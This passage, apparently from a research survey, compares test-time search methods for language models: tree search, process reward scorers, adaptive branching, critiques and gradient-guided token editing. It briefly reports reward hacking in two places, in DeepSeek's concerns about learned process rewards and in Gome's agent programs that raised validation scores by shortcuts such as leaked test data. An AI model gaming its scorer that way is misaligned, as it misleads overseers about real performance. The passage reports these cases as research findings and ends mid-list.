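A 33-billion-parameter model with search did better overall than GPT-4 without it. However, unlike the chains, the search was given only legal moves to choose from, and part of its reward counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement already met. This is close to having an exact checker for unfinished solutions.

There is no such help in grade-school mathematics, where search had a much smaller lead. On GSM8K, ten cycles of search scored 48.6%, and a majority vote over ten chains scored 46.8%. Voting over the answers found during the search raised its score to 51.6%. Ten cycles also took more computation than ten chains, because each cycle generates several candidate steps and samples several answers to each to measure their agreement. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) tries to reduce this computation by branching only where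 it seems necessary, and reports lower token use for reasoning-as-planning on Blocksworld, though on only ten test cases.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Tree search uses its scorer at every level, so errors can accumulate. If a search keeps only one branch per level and its scorer picks a correct one 90% of the time, the chance that it is still on a correct path after six steps is 0.9⁶, or 53%. At 98% per step, the chance is 89%. Keeping several branches reduces this risk, since a correct one only has to be among those kept. In the Game of 24, cutting the beam from five branches to one reduced tree-of-thought's success rate from 74% to 45%.

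*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to outperform best-of-five selection. The scorer had access to the correct answer but inverted its score at random with a chosen probability, which set its accuracy. The generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries or short Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. At each accuracy level, the scorer guided both Monte Carlo tree search and best-of-five selection. Tree search consistently did worse than best-of-five when the scorer's accuracy was 80% or below. At 90%, its performance rose sharply and exceeded that of best-of-five.

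Even with a perfect scorer, tree search scored only moderately higher than best-of-five. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, tree search scored 76.2% and best-of-five 71.0%. On GSM8K the scores were 73.0% and 64.1%, but tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 problems, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Most scorers available in early 2024 were less than 90% accurate. Shown a correct and an incorrect query from Spider, CodeLlama-13B gave the correct one the higher score 58% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 76.5% of the time. The only scorer to exceed 90% was GPT-4-Turbo, which reached 94% on GSM8K, but it was too expensive for Chen and colleagues to use in their searches. Running the programs helped GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on Spider rose from 67% to 90% when it rejected programs that crashed and saw the output of the rest.

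Even with these improved scorers, the tree search trailed best-of-five on Spider in all three pairings and led by at most two points on Bird, a harder set of database queries. It also took about 270 seconds per question on Bird, against 17 for best-of-five. Chen and colleagues looked at the 28 Spider questions that, with the strongest scorer, best-of-five got right and the tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial query had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

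The 90% figure is a rough guide because it comes from one small generator and two kinds of task. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real scorer tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of error. In addition, the scores were based on finished programs. Chen and colleagues had tried scoring partial programs directly, which would have taken much less compute, but the models struggled to do it.

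### Training a scorer for unfinished mathematics

A process reward model is trained to do the job that those models struggled with. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) trains one for mathematics and uses it in a method called DREAM. The program labels each step without human judgment by sampling five continuations from it and marking the step as good if at least one reaches the right answer. A good label therefore means only that the model that wrote the step can still reach the answer from there, not that the step is correct. If each continuation succeeds with probability 0.1, the step gets a good label 41% of the time, compared with 97% at probability 0.5. So the scorer learns to weed out hopeless steps but is much less able to separate fair steps from excellent ones.

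DREAM also splits each step into a plan ("find the number of white bolts") and its execution ("2/2 = 1"). It samples several plans and keeps the best, then samples several executions of that plan and keeps the best of those. This needs fewer samples for the same reason that tree search needs fewer than full rollouts. If plans and executions are each sound one time in four, sampling them together takes 16 attempts on average, while sampling them separately takes four plans and four executions. A variant of DREAM stops sampling early when enough candidates score above a threshold and samples more when they all score badly. It stopped early on about 80% of steps on GSM8K, but only about 5% on the harder MATH problems, where it gained little.

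On MATH-500, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, DREAM scored 61.0% at its smallest budget, about 2,000 tokens per question, and 72.6% with about 15,600. Majority voting scored 51.4% at its largest budget, about 13,200 tokens. On 40 problems from a 2023 American high-school competition, which were harder than the scorer's training data, the adaptive variant solved 24 and majority voting solved 12 with similar numbers of tokens.

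A larger reward model helped on the harder problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.6% with a 32-billion-weight reward model and 65.6% with a 7-billion-weight one. On GSM8K, the two gave the same accuracy at all but the smallest budget. The larger reward model has four times as many weights as the generator it guides, a difference that token counts don't reflect.

It is hard to tell how much of DREAM's lead over the vote comes from the tree, because the vote uses no reward model and the experiments have no best-of-N baseline that picks among finished answers with the same scorer. An ordinary beam search with that scorer also did far better than the vote. DREAM generally beat this beam search, which is good evidence for separating plans from executions. The evidence for the tree itself is weaker, since the scorer has 32 billion weights and was trained on some 800,000 labelled examples, and using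 it to rank complete rollouts might have achieved much of the gain.

### Deciding between a new answer and a better one

Trees usually have a fixed width, with the same number of candidates at every branching point. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, argue that a fixed width wastes large budgets, because a generator can produce a new answer every time and so repeated sampling keeps helping. In their method, adaptive branching, each node is a complete answer rather than a partial solution. At every node the program either goes wider, by asking for a fresh answer, or goes deeper, by revising an existing one using feedback such as failed tests.

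The program chooses by Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the score that each option will bring, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the higher draw. In one version, every option starts with half a point for and half a point against, and a score s between 0 and 1 adds s points for and 1 − s points against. Suppose three fresh answers scored 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the only revision so far scored 0.8. "Wider" then has 1.4 points out of 4, an average of 0.35, and "deeper" has 1.3 out of 2, an average of 0.65. The program will usually revise, but it will sometimes generate a fresh answer because the distribution for "deeper" is still broad after only one revision.

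Misaki and colleagues tested adaptive branching on Code Contest, a set of competitive programming problems. The search scored programs on the tests published with each problem, and hidden tests decided whether the final program was correct. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls per problem, adaptive branching beat both repeated sampling and a Monte Carlo tree search with five children per node at most of the budgets tested. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, and the two best versions of adaptive branching did better at larger budgets, which ran up to 512 calls. Results on three machine-learning competitions were more mixed, and in one of them a version of adaptive branching finished slightly behind repeated sampling.

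All of these tasks come with a scorer that runs code, and Misaki and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search typically improves results on mathematics and programming by 10–40% over greedy decoding, a weak baseline, but helps only marginally on open-ended writing. They also warn against search on easy questions and on tasks where scoring leaves little of the budget for exploring. Spending roughly 20–30% of the computation on scoring has worked well across the studies they cover.

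### DeepSeek's negative result and the replies

The best-known case against tree search comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it built its R1 reasoning model. The paper lists process rewards and Monte Carlo tree search as failed attempts from early in the project.

The objections to process rewards were that a "step" is hard to define in general reasoning, that both people and models struggle to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and that optimising against a learned scorer invites reward hacking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project as a sequence of decisions, quotes DeepSeek's view that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Countering the hacking would have required retraining the scorer repeatedly.

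DeepSeek tried to copy AlphaGo with a tree search guided by a value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is. DeepSeek trained both the generator and the value model on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle. There are vastly more possible continuations in text than in chess, and limiting how often the search could extend each node made it settle on mediocre solutions. A value model precise enough to guide every step also proved hard to train, so the cycle didn't lead to steady improvement.

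DeepSeek instead trained the generator by reinforcement learning on whole rollouts, with exact checkers for the final answers. The accuracy of R1-Zero, the first version, on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and self-consistency raised it to 86.7%. The rollouts also grew longer and came to include checking, reconsidering and trying alternatives, so a single rollout did much of what an external tree search does.

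This result is mainly about training, and it is weaker evidence about test-time search than its reputation suggests. According to the same account, process rewards are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and tree search with a ready-made value model can improve answers at inference. Training also puts different pressure on the scorer than search does. Training uses thousands of updates to push a generator towards whatever the scorer overrates, while a search exposes the scorer to a limited set of candidates for one question. A search can still find outputs that the scorer overrates, as with Chen and colleagues' wrong queries, but it doesn't teach the generator to produce them.

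Defenders of tree search have also responded to DeepSeek using its own approach, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *DeepSearch* (2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to this kind of training. It compares all the unfinished leaves of the tree at once and extends the best one, rather than descending from the root, so a poor early score can't keep it from finding a promising partial solution. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues point to projects such as rStar-Math, which trains small models on solutions found by tree search. They concede that learned process rewards still fall well short of exact checkers, and that reliable ones exist mainly for narrow domains such as mathematics.

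Another line of work trains models to search by themselves. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Searchformer, which learns to imitate a classical search algorithm on the puzzle game Sokoban, and a 7-billion-parameter model that learns to reflect on its steps and explore alternatives as it writes.

DeepSeek's objection to steps is stronger for long rollouts like these than it was in 2023. In one R1-Zero example, the model works through some algebra, then starts again from the original equation. A scorer that rates the first attempt poorly would prune a rollout that was about to correct itself. DREAM's labels avoid this in principle because they measure only whether the model can still reach the right answer. But they require five continuations per step, and R1-Zero's rollouts could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Adaptive branching avoids the problem entirely because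 each node is a complete answer, and the generator can reason at any length within it.

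## How much a search learns from each evaluation

A search over complete answers, such as adaptive branching, depends on the score each one receives, and an exact checker's scores carry very little information. Almost every wrong answer gets the same zero, a problem called reward sparsity. On an AIME problem, a zero for the answer 113 doesn't show which of the other 999 possible values is correct. One check provides 0.08 bits of information on average if the generator has a 1% chance of being right, and one bit if it has a 50% chance.

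A graded outcome reward gives different wrong answers different scores, but it arrives only after hundreds of tokens and doesn't show which step failed. To find that step from final results alone, a program has to sample several continuations from each step, as DREAM does to label its training data. With five continuations at each of ten steps, diagnosing one solution takes 50 rollouts.

Best-of-N with a checker can work with sparse rewards because it needs only one success. Sparse rewards are a bigger problem for methods that use scores to steer the next attempt, as *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows for the score-function gradient. In reinforcement learning, the estimate of this gradient usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. If every sampled attempt fails and the baseline equals the failing reward, each term is zero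 and the update does nothing. Test-time search can have the same problem, and LatentSeek's experiments include a test with an all-or-nothing reward.

Liu and colleagues replace the checker with a denser score. They keep the agent's reasoning, swap its final answer for the correct one, and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer. Two failed attempts then get different scores if one makes the correct answer more probable than the other does. The method needs the correct answer, so it suits training but can't help a user with a new question.

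### Four kinds of feedback

Scorers differ in how much information they return about each answer. The table is based on a 200-token solution with ten steps and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Feedback | What one evaluation returns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward or exact checker | 1 number | A reward model, or something to check against |
| Process reward | 10 numbers, one per step | A model trained to score unfinished solutions |
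| Written critique | A few sentences on what to change | A model that can diagnose the answer |
| Reward gradient | 20 million numbers, one per position and vocabulary token | A differentiable reward model |

A gradient contains less information than 20 million independent numbers would, because the reward model first converts each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers, and the 100,000 entries at each position are all calculated from the gradient for that vector. The search also has to do further work to turn the gradient into a change of token. Even so, the gradient provides information about every position at once, including the early steps that an outcome reward can't evaluate separately.

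### The dimension argument

The classical case for gradients comes from optimisation theory. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) explains the framework. A method can get information about a function only by submitting points to an "oracle", which returns the function's value and, for first-order methods, its gradient. The theory counts how many oracle calls the method needs to reach a given accuracy on the hardest function in a class.

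A zeroth-order method can estimate a gradient by trying a small random step. Write f for the function, x for the current point with n coordinates, u for a random Gaussian direction and μ for a small step size. The estimate is

g = u · ( f(x + μu) − f(x) ) / μ.

As μ shrinks, the average of g approaches the true gradient. But a single estimate is mostly noise, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The average squared length of g is about n times that of the true gradient, so the method needs a step size about n times smaller than it would with the true gradient.

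Suppose f is the squared distance to an unknown target. The gradient points directly away from the target, so one step of the right length in the opposite direction reaches it. A method that picks a random direction and moves to the best point on that line removes, on average, 1/n of the remaining squared distance, where n is the number of coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, it needs about 690 steps to halve the squared distance.

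*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proves that methods using only function values usually need at most n times more iterations than standard gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. In a convex function, every local minimum is also a global minimum. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) studies the case where each value is a noisy sample. With two values per step, the error after k steps shrinks like √(n/k), compared with √(1/k) with gradients, so reaching the same accuracy again takes n times as many steps. The paper also proves that no method can do much better from such values.

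Even without noise, the number of values needed to minimize a smooth convex function to moderate accuracy has to grow in proportion to n. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for searches that get exact values and have unlimited computation between queries.

Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), the first version of the 2017 paper, restates the known result that a program can compute all n partial derivatives of a function with at most about four times the computation needed for one function value, if it has enough memory to store the intermediate results.

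### Does the argument apply to text?

Best-of-N, which uses only reward values, often finds a better answer within 64 samples, even though a 200-token answer has 20 million logits. If the number of steps needed grew in proportion to the number of logits, a value-only search could take up to 20 million times as many steps as a gradient search.

The theorems compare two ways of minimizing a bowl-shaped function, but a reward model's score over logits isn't bowl-shaped. For functions with many local minima, Nesterov's guarantees cover only progress towards points where the slope is zero, which may be poor answers. The theorems also apply to continuous variables, whereas a finished answer must consist of whole tokens.

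Sampling from a trained generator is far from blind search. If a single rollout is right with probability p, it takes about 0.69/p rollouts to have an even chance of a right answer, whatever the vocabulary size or the answer's length. Length matters only indirectly, because p tends to fall as solutions need more steps, at a rate that depends on how often the generator errs.

Gasnikov and colleagues describe how interior-point methods, a family of algorithms for convex problems, generally outperformed methods that were provably optimal. This was possible because interior-point methods use the internal structure of the problem, while the optimality proofs cover only methods that use nothing beyond the oracle's outputs. A trained generator gives a text search a similar advantage.

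The dimension argument applies more directly to methods that add random noise to continuous vectors, such as LTPO, whose update has the same form as the classical estimate. Four vectors of 4,096 numbers each would give n of about 16,000. This is still a worst case, because if the reward changes along only a few directions, random movement along the others does little harm and the effective dimension is much smaller.

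### Separating the gradient from the reward model

Wang and colleagues motivate ∇-Reasoner by arguing that value-only search is inefficient because reward feedback is often sparse, while most reward models are differentiable and their gradients can give the search a direction. This argument combines two changes, replacing a checker's zeros with a reward model's graded scores and replacing those scores with their gradient.

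First-order search needs a reward model because a checker has no useful gradient. Zeroth-order search can use a reward model too. If eight answers are all wrong, a checker gives them all zero, but a reward model returns eight different scores, which best-of-N or tree search can use to rank them. Part of the relief from sparse rewards therefore comes from the reward model and doesn't require gradients. The ranking may not be worth following, though, because a wrong answer with a higher score isn't necessarily closer to a right one.

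A fair test of the gradient keeps the reward model fixed and changes only what the search receives from it. One measurement by Wang and colleagues comes close. With plain sampling, about 66% of candidates failed to raise the reward, as the 1/k rule predicts. When candidates were chosen after gradient steps on the logits, 29% to 40% failed, depending on the generator, so the chance of an improvement roughly doubled.

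That gain is real, but it is far smaller than the factor the dimension argument suggests. Some of it may also arise because ∇-Reasoner's candidates continue from text the search has already accepted, whereas plain samples start again from the question. A control that changed tokens at random and kept everything else the same would show how much the gradient contributes.

Using gradients also restricts the choice of scorer. ∇-Reasoner needs a reward model that shares the generator's vocabulary, and any gradient-based method needs access to the reward model's weights. A search that uses only reward values can use any scorer, including a test suite or a model behind a paid interface. A gradient-based method can still use a checker to accept or reject finished answers, but it needs a learned reward model to determine the direction of each change.

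### How noisy process rewards are

Process rewards return more numbers than outcome rewards, but each number is less reliable. Part of the noise comes from the training labels. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that many scorers learn from a few sampled continuations, and that existing methods often reduce the results to a single number. Suppose three of five continuations from a step reach the right answer. This happens 35% of the time if the true success rate is 0.6, but also 20% of the time if it is 0.8 and 13% of the time if it is 0.3. The paper describes a scorer trained to output both a score and its reliability, and the search uses both to decide when to stop and which uncertain partial solution to continue.

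*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares scorers for beam search with a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, on two sets of math problems. A scorer trained on automatically produced step labels did much worse than one trained only on final outcomes, and its results varied more with the number of candidates per step. More detailed labels don't help if they are often wrong. The paper's own method, which combines both kinds of label, did best overall.

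Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model what noise does to a search. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise of typical size σ. One candidate is right, and its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. With n candidates, the best-scoring wrong one gets a bonus of about σ · √(2 ln(n − 1)) just for being the luckiest of many. That bonus exceeds Δ once n passes

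1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

This limit is about 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when Δ is twice σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ. A small improvement in a scorer can therefore justify a much wider search.

One study compared perplexity and a trained process reward model as scorers for beam search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beams of one to four partial solutions. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that generated it, didn't help at any width. At width four, accuracy with perplexity was flat for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.4 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9 points lower for Mistral-7B. With the process reward model, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points respectively.

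The experiment is strong evidence that the quality of the scorer matters, but weaker evidence for the formula. Dalal and colleagues didn't test beams wide enough to find where the process reward model stops helping. The formula also assumes that only one candidate is right, however many the search generates. If a fixed share of candidates is right instead and the noise is random, a larger pool makes the top-scoring candidate more likely to be right. Even a scorer that returned pure noise would leave accuracy unchanged, because it would pick at random. So if perplexity really lowered accuracy (Llama's standard error at width four was 3.4 points), it must have tended to score wrong steps above right ones.

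A search can also fail when its scores are accurate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which every score is the correct average outcome of the generator's continuations, yet beam search fails unless its width grows exponentially with the number of steps. The average can be higher for a branch where most continuations are fairly good than for a branch that contains the best answer but usually ends badly. In one construction with 40 steps, a beam of half a million partial solutions would drop the best one.

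### Written critiques as a middle course

A critique can identify the faulty step and suggest a repair, which a single score can't do, and it doesn't require a differentiable scorer. The generator takes the critique as input and writes a new answer, so the search stays among texts the generator would plausibly produce.

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns reward scores into critiques. Its method, TPO, samples five answers and scores them with a reward model. It prompts the generator to explain why the highest-scoring answer beats the lowest-scoring one, write suggestions from that explanation, and produce five new answers that follow the suggestions. After two rounds, TPO returns the highest-scoring of all fifteen answers.

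TPO is a zeroth-order search by the definitions used here because it computes no derivatives, although Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the suggestions a "textual gradient". The first critique uses the reward model only to identify the best and worst of the five answers. There are 20 such pairs, so the reward model contributes at most 4.3 bits. The rest of the critique is the generator's guess at why one answer scored higher than the other.

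The guess seems to be useful when the generator is strong. On MATH-500, TPO raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model without preference training from 61.8% to 71.2% with 15 answers, and to 71.8% with 120. On three sets of general requests, GPT-4 as judge preferred TPO's answer to the best of 30 samples 65.2% of the time, and to the best of 60 samples 57.5% of the time. TPO's answer counts leave out the four extra calls that write the explanations and suggestions.

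For mathematics, Li and colleagues compare TPO only with single answers, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from the benefit of choosing among fifteen answers. Wang and colleagues ran TPO as a baseline for ∇-Reasoner, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a smaller budget of two answers per round. TPO scored 77.6% on MATH-500 and 6.7% on the 2024 AIME, while best-of-eight scored 77.8% and 22.5%. The critiques can even do harm when the generator is weak. In Li and colleagues' own test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward scores fell from round to round.

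### Gome and the comparison with tree search

Critiques can contain much more information when the evaluation produces a detailed record. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (*Reasoning as Gradient*, 2026) built Gome, an agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. They tested it on MLE-Bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions, with 12 hours and one GPU per task.

In each round, Gome runs its current program and collects the validation score, the error messages, the training logs and the changes since its best version. A language model checks whether the score rose for a legitimate reason and whether the last idea worked, then proposes the next change. Several copies of this process run in parallel and share a memory of successful ideas. Zhang and colleagues argue that tree search wastes most of the information from each run, because it reduces the run to a score and uses the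 score only to decide which branch to keep.

To test this, they built a version of Gome that uses Monte Carlo tree search but keeps the same prompts and software. The table shows the share of competitions in which each version earned a medal, for five of the ten language models they tried.

| Language model | Gome | Tree-search version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 13.8% |
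| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| o3 | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 28.0% |

Gome did better than tree search with the strongest models but worse with the weakest. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak model confidently follows its own faulty diagnoses, whereas tree search hedges by trying many branches. With weak and middling models, the two methods differ by one or two competitions out of 75, so it is uncertain how strong a model must be for Gome to do better. With GPT-5, Gome leads by about five competitions, much more than the variation between runs.

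The diagnosis appears to cause much of that lead. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with simple prompts to fix errors, GPT-5's medal rate fell to 25.8%, below that of the tree-search version, and the share of rounds that produced an accepted improvement fell from 41.1% to 22.6%. Gome's checks also caught two thirds of the cases in which a program raised its validation score by a shortcut, such as using leaked test data, while selection by score alone caught none.

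Detailed feedback is more useful in Gome's setting than in most mathematics problems. Each evaluation can mean training a model, so a 12-hour time limit allows few of them, and the logs contain facts that the language model couldn't have worked out. A critique of a worked solution doesn't have this outside information unless a program can run part of the solution. Machine-learning programs can also usually be repaired, while a mathematical approach may be a dead end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their "gradient" is an analogy and lacks the guarantees of a real gradient, and that a search guided by it can get stuck when a task needs a fundamentally different approach.

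## Turning a reward gradient into a change of text

A written critique, like the ones Gome uses, describes a change that a generator can make, but a reward gradient usually doesn't. The gradient specifies small shifts in each token's embedding, the vector that the reward model looks up for that token, and a slightly shifted embedding almost never belongs to any token.

Tokens are discrete, so a reward gradient can't be applied to text directly. Researchers have worked around this by replacing each token with a weighted mixture of tokens, by keeping real tokens but treating them as mixtures when computing the gradient, or by using the gradient only to rank possible replacements.

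### Mixtures of tokens

To mix tokens, a program gives each position a set of weights over the vocabulary, such as 90% "4" and 10% "5", and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. It computes the weights by applying the softmax function to logits. A small change in a logit changes the score slightly, so the program can follow the gradient to adjust the logits. It turns the mixtures back into tokens at the end.

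Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, used such mixtures to make a generator satisfy constraints. Their method repeats the update

z ← z − η · ∇E(z) + noise,

where z holds the logits for every position, η is the step size, and E is an energy, a number that is low when the text is good. The noise starts large and shrinks. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, explores early on and settles later. COLD had no trained reward model. Its energy added up differentiable scores for fluency, for fit with the text that follows, and for overlap with required words.

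One task was to write the missing middle of a three-sentence story, which is awkward for a generator that works from left to right and can't take the ending into account. In one story the narrator buys red shoes and ends up with a white pair with no heels. COLD's middle sentence was "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock." COLD used a generator with 1.5 billion weights, took 2,000 steps to produce each text of 10 to 20 tokens, and then chose the best of 16 or more samples.

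Converting the mixtures back to text by taking the highest-weighted token at each position tends to give clumsy sentences, because the constraints compete with fluency. COLD instead takes the generator's k most probable next tokens, given the text so far, and picks the one with the highest logit in the mixture. Human raters scored the grammar at 4.38 out of 5 with k = 2 and 3.80 with k = 100, while overall coherence hardly changed. So in the best setting, k = 2, the gradient search chose between only the generator's two most probable tokens for most positions.

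SEA keeps most of this method but replaces the hand-built scores with a reward model plus the generator's log-probability. It starts from the logits of an ordinary answer and runs four searches at once from different starting points. Because the number of positions is fixed in advance, the result may stop mid-sentence or repeat itself, so Yuan and colleagues have the generator rewrite the answer at the end.

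SEA also differs in using the straight-through estimator to handle mixtures. A reward model is trained on real text, so its score for an average of two embeddings may mean little. In the forward pass, SEA therefore gives the reward model only the most probable token at each position. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if each position held the soft mixture.

As the logits change, the score stays constant until a different token has the highest logit at some position, and then the score jumps. Between jumps, the search follows the gradient of a slightly different function from the one it is trying to increase.

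### Why a better token can get a smaller push

Suppose a position has three possible tokens. Write pᵢ for the probability of token i and gᵢ for the reward gradient on its weight, which estimates how fast the reward rises as weight moves onto that token. The program adjusts logits, and raising one logit takes probability away from the other tokens. By the chain rule, the gradient for logit i is

pᵢ · (gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ).

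The sum is the average reward gradient under the current probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Reward gradient | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | −0.126 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.077 |
| C | 0.01 | 5 | 0.049 |

The average reward is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.14. C's reward is five times B's, but B gets the bigger push because it is nine times as probable. If the reward gradients stay fixed and the step size is 1, B overtakes A after seven steps and C takes the lead only after thirteen, so a search that stops after ten steps returns B.

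This problem is worse with real vocabularies, where most of the 100,000 tokens at a position have a tiny probability. A token with one chance in a million would be pushed less than a ten-thousandth as much as B, even with C's reward gradient. Gradients on logits therefore rarely make an improbable token likely. This gives some protection against nonsense, but it weakens the main argument for gradients, which is that they can reach good answers the generator seldom writes.

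An optimiser can reduce this effect. SEA uses Adam, which rescales each logit's step by the size of that logit's recent gradients, so a small gradient can produce nearly as large a step as a large one. The limit is then how far the logits can move. When Lin and Zhang ran SEA on reasoning questions as a baseline for GGRO, they used 100 steps of size 0.01, so a logit could move by about 1, ignoring noise. If the leading token's logit falls by 1 and a rival's rises by 1, the rival can overcome at most a roughly sevenfold disadvantage in probability.

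In one of Yuan and colleagues' safety examples, "However", a natural way to begin a refusal, gained more probability than any other token at the first position of an answer to a harmful request. Its probability rose about twelvefold, from 0.022% to 0.26%, but it was still very unlikely.

### A slope is a poor guide to a jump

Whatever the tokens' probabilities, the gradient is also unreliable because a token swap is a large jump. The standard estimate of its effect is

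change in reward ≈ g · (e_new − e_old),

where g is the gradient at the old embedding and the e's are the two embeddings. This is exact only if the reward changes along a straight line between them.

Suppose instead that the reward along the way from the old token (t = 0) to the new one (t = 1) is 2t − 3t². The slope at the start is 2, so the estimated gain is 2 points. The true reward peaks a third of the way along, where there is no token, and at the new token it is 1 point lower than at the old one.

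Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the same estimate when training models by reinforcement learning, to work out how much each token contributed to a step's process reward. Replacing each token in turn with a neutral one would take a separate pass through the reward model for every token. The gradient gives estimates for all the tokens after one forward and one backward pass.

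Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the estimates are useful but rough. They kept the ordinary step reward as a baseline because the estimates can be noisy. They also compared neutral replacements by average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. The padding token, a real token that almost never occurs inside an answer, led to 53.8%, the average of all embeddings to 52.5%, and an all-zero embedding to 51.4%. They suspect that the estimate is less reliable for the last two because the reward model was not trained on such vectors, and the same concern applies to soft mixtures.

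Wu and colleagues got slightly better training results when they used only the size of each estimate (53.8%) than when they also used its sign (52.6%). This matters for search, which needs the sign to tell whether a change would raise or lower the reward. But the result is only weak evidence that the signs are wrong, since Wu and colleagues instead explain it by an imbalance between positive and negative terms within a step.

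Changing many positions at once can also fail, because the gradient at each position assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. For example, the equation "3 + 2 = 6" is false, and changing 3 to 4, 2 to 3, or 6 to 5 would correct it. Making all three changes gives "4 + 3 = 5", which is also false. A method that updates every position together can easily make this mistake, which in prose produces sentences whose halves don't match.

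SEA's results are mixed, which fits these worries. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks with a small generator, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On GSM8K, SEA scored 58.0%, best-of-64 scored 57.0% and a single answer scored 32.0%. On MATH, SEA scored 32.0%, best-of-64 scored 16.0% and a single answer scored 27.5%.

The MATH comparison is hard to interpret. Best-of-eight got a lower average reward than the single answer (4.8 against 6.2), which shouldn't happen if both came from the same distribution, so the sampling probably hurt the baselines. The reward model also seems to have been unreliable on this material, since accuracy fell as best-of-N found higher rewards. SEA reached the highest reward and yet was more accurate. Its rewriting pass, which gives the generator another attempt at the answer, may explain some of that, and none of the ablations removes this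 pass.

In Lin and Zhang's own tests, SEA helped a generator with 8 billion weights but lowered the MMLU-Pro accuracy of one with 3 billion from 39.5% without search to 30.7%. They attribute the drop to incoherent text, which they say a weak generator can't repair in the rewriting pass. Their paper proposes a competing method, but they did tune each baseline's settings.

### Ranking replacements at one position

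A program can avoid mixtures by computing the gradient at the actual tokens and using it to rank possible replacements. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) introduces a method called DAB that does this. For each position, DAB applies a softmax to the reward gradients and samples a token from the result, without using the generator's probabilities. In the three-token example, at a temperature of 1, C would have a 97.6% chance of selection, B 1.8% and A 0.7%.

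A sequence of tokens chosen this way would be gibberish, so DAB uses it only as a guide. The generator rewrites the whole answer from left to right, with a larger penalty on candidate tokens whose embeddings are farther from the suggested token's. Where the suggestion makes no sense, the generator can choose a token with a similar meaning that fits the sentence. DAB repeats the two stages for several rounds and returns the version that best satisfies the constraint.

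Pynadath and Zhang argue that continuous updates change too few tokens because each step stays close to the current sequence. They compared DAB with BOLT, an earlier method that uses gradients to adjust a continuous bias on the generator's logits. Over 50 steps, DAB changed more positions per step and tried more different tokens at each position, and its text stayed fluent while BOLT's became less fluent. DAB was also more than twice as fast because it doesn't backpropagate through the generation of the answer.

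DAB also beat COLD. When asked for text with a positive tone, DAB produced more fluent output, and a separate classifier gave it an average 89% probability of being positive, compared with 52% for COLD's. The texts were at most 50 tokens long, and the score that guided the writing came from a small classifier or a word-overlap function. Judging whether a page of algebra is right is much harder, and the gradient of a large reward model is noisier as a result.

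### How GGRO works

Lin and Zhang took DAB's ranking and used it sparingly. GGRO leaves most of the answer alone and changes one token at a time.

The generator writes greedily while the program tracks the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when the generator is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. When the entropy passes a threshold, the program ends the current segment. Lin and Zhang cite earlier findings that errors cluster at uncertain positions, and that reward models score text more reliably when it ends at such positions than at arbitrary ones. Their threshold for reasoning questions was 2.0, which (with natural logarithms) is the entropy of an even choice among about seven tokens.

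The program then tries to improve the segment:

1. It scores the segment with the reward model and backpropagates to the segment's first position.
2. It takes the token that the gradient ranks highest for that position and inserts it at the start of the segment.
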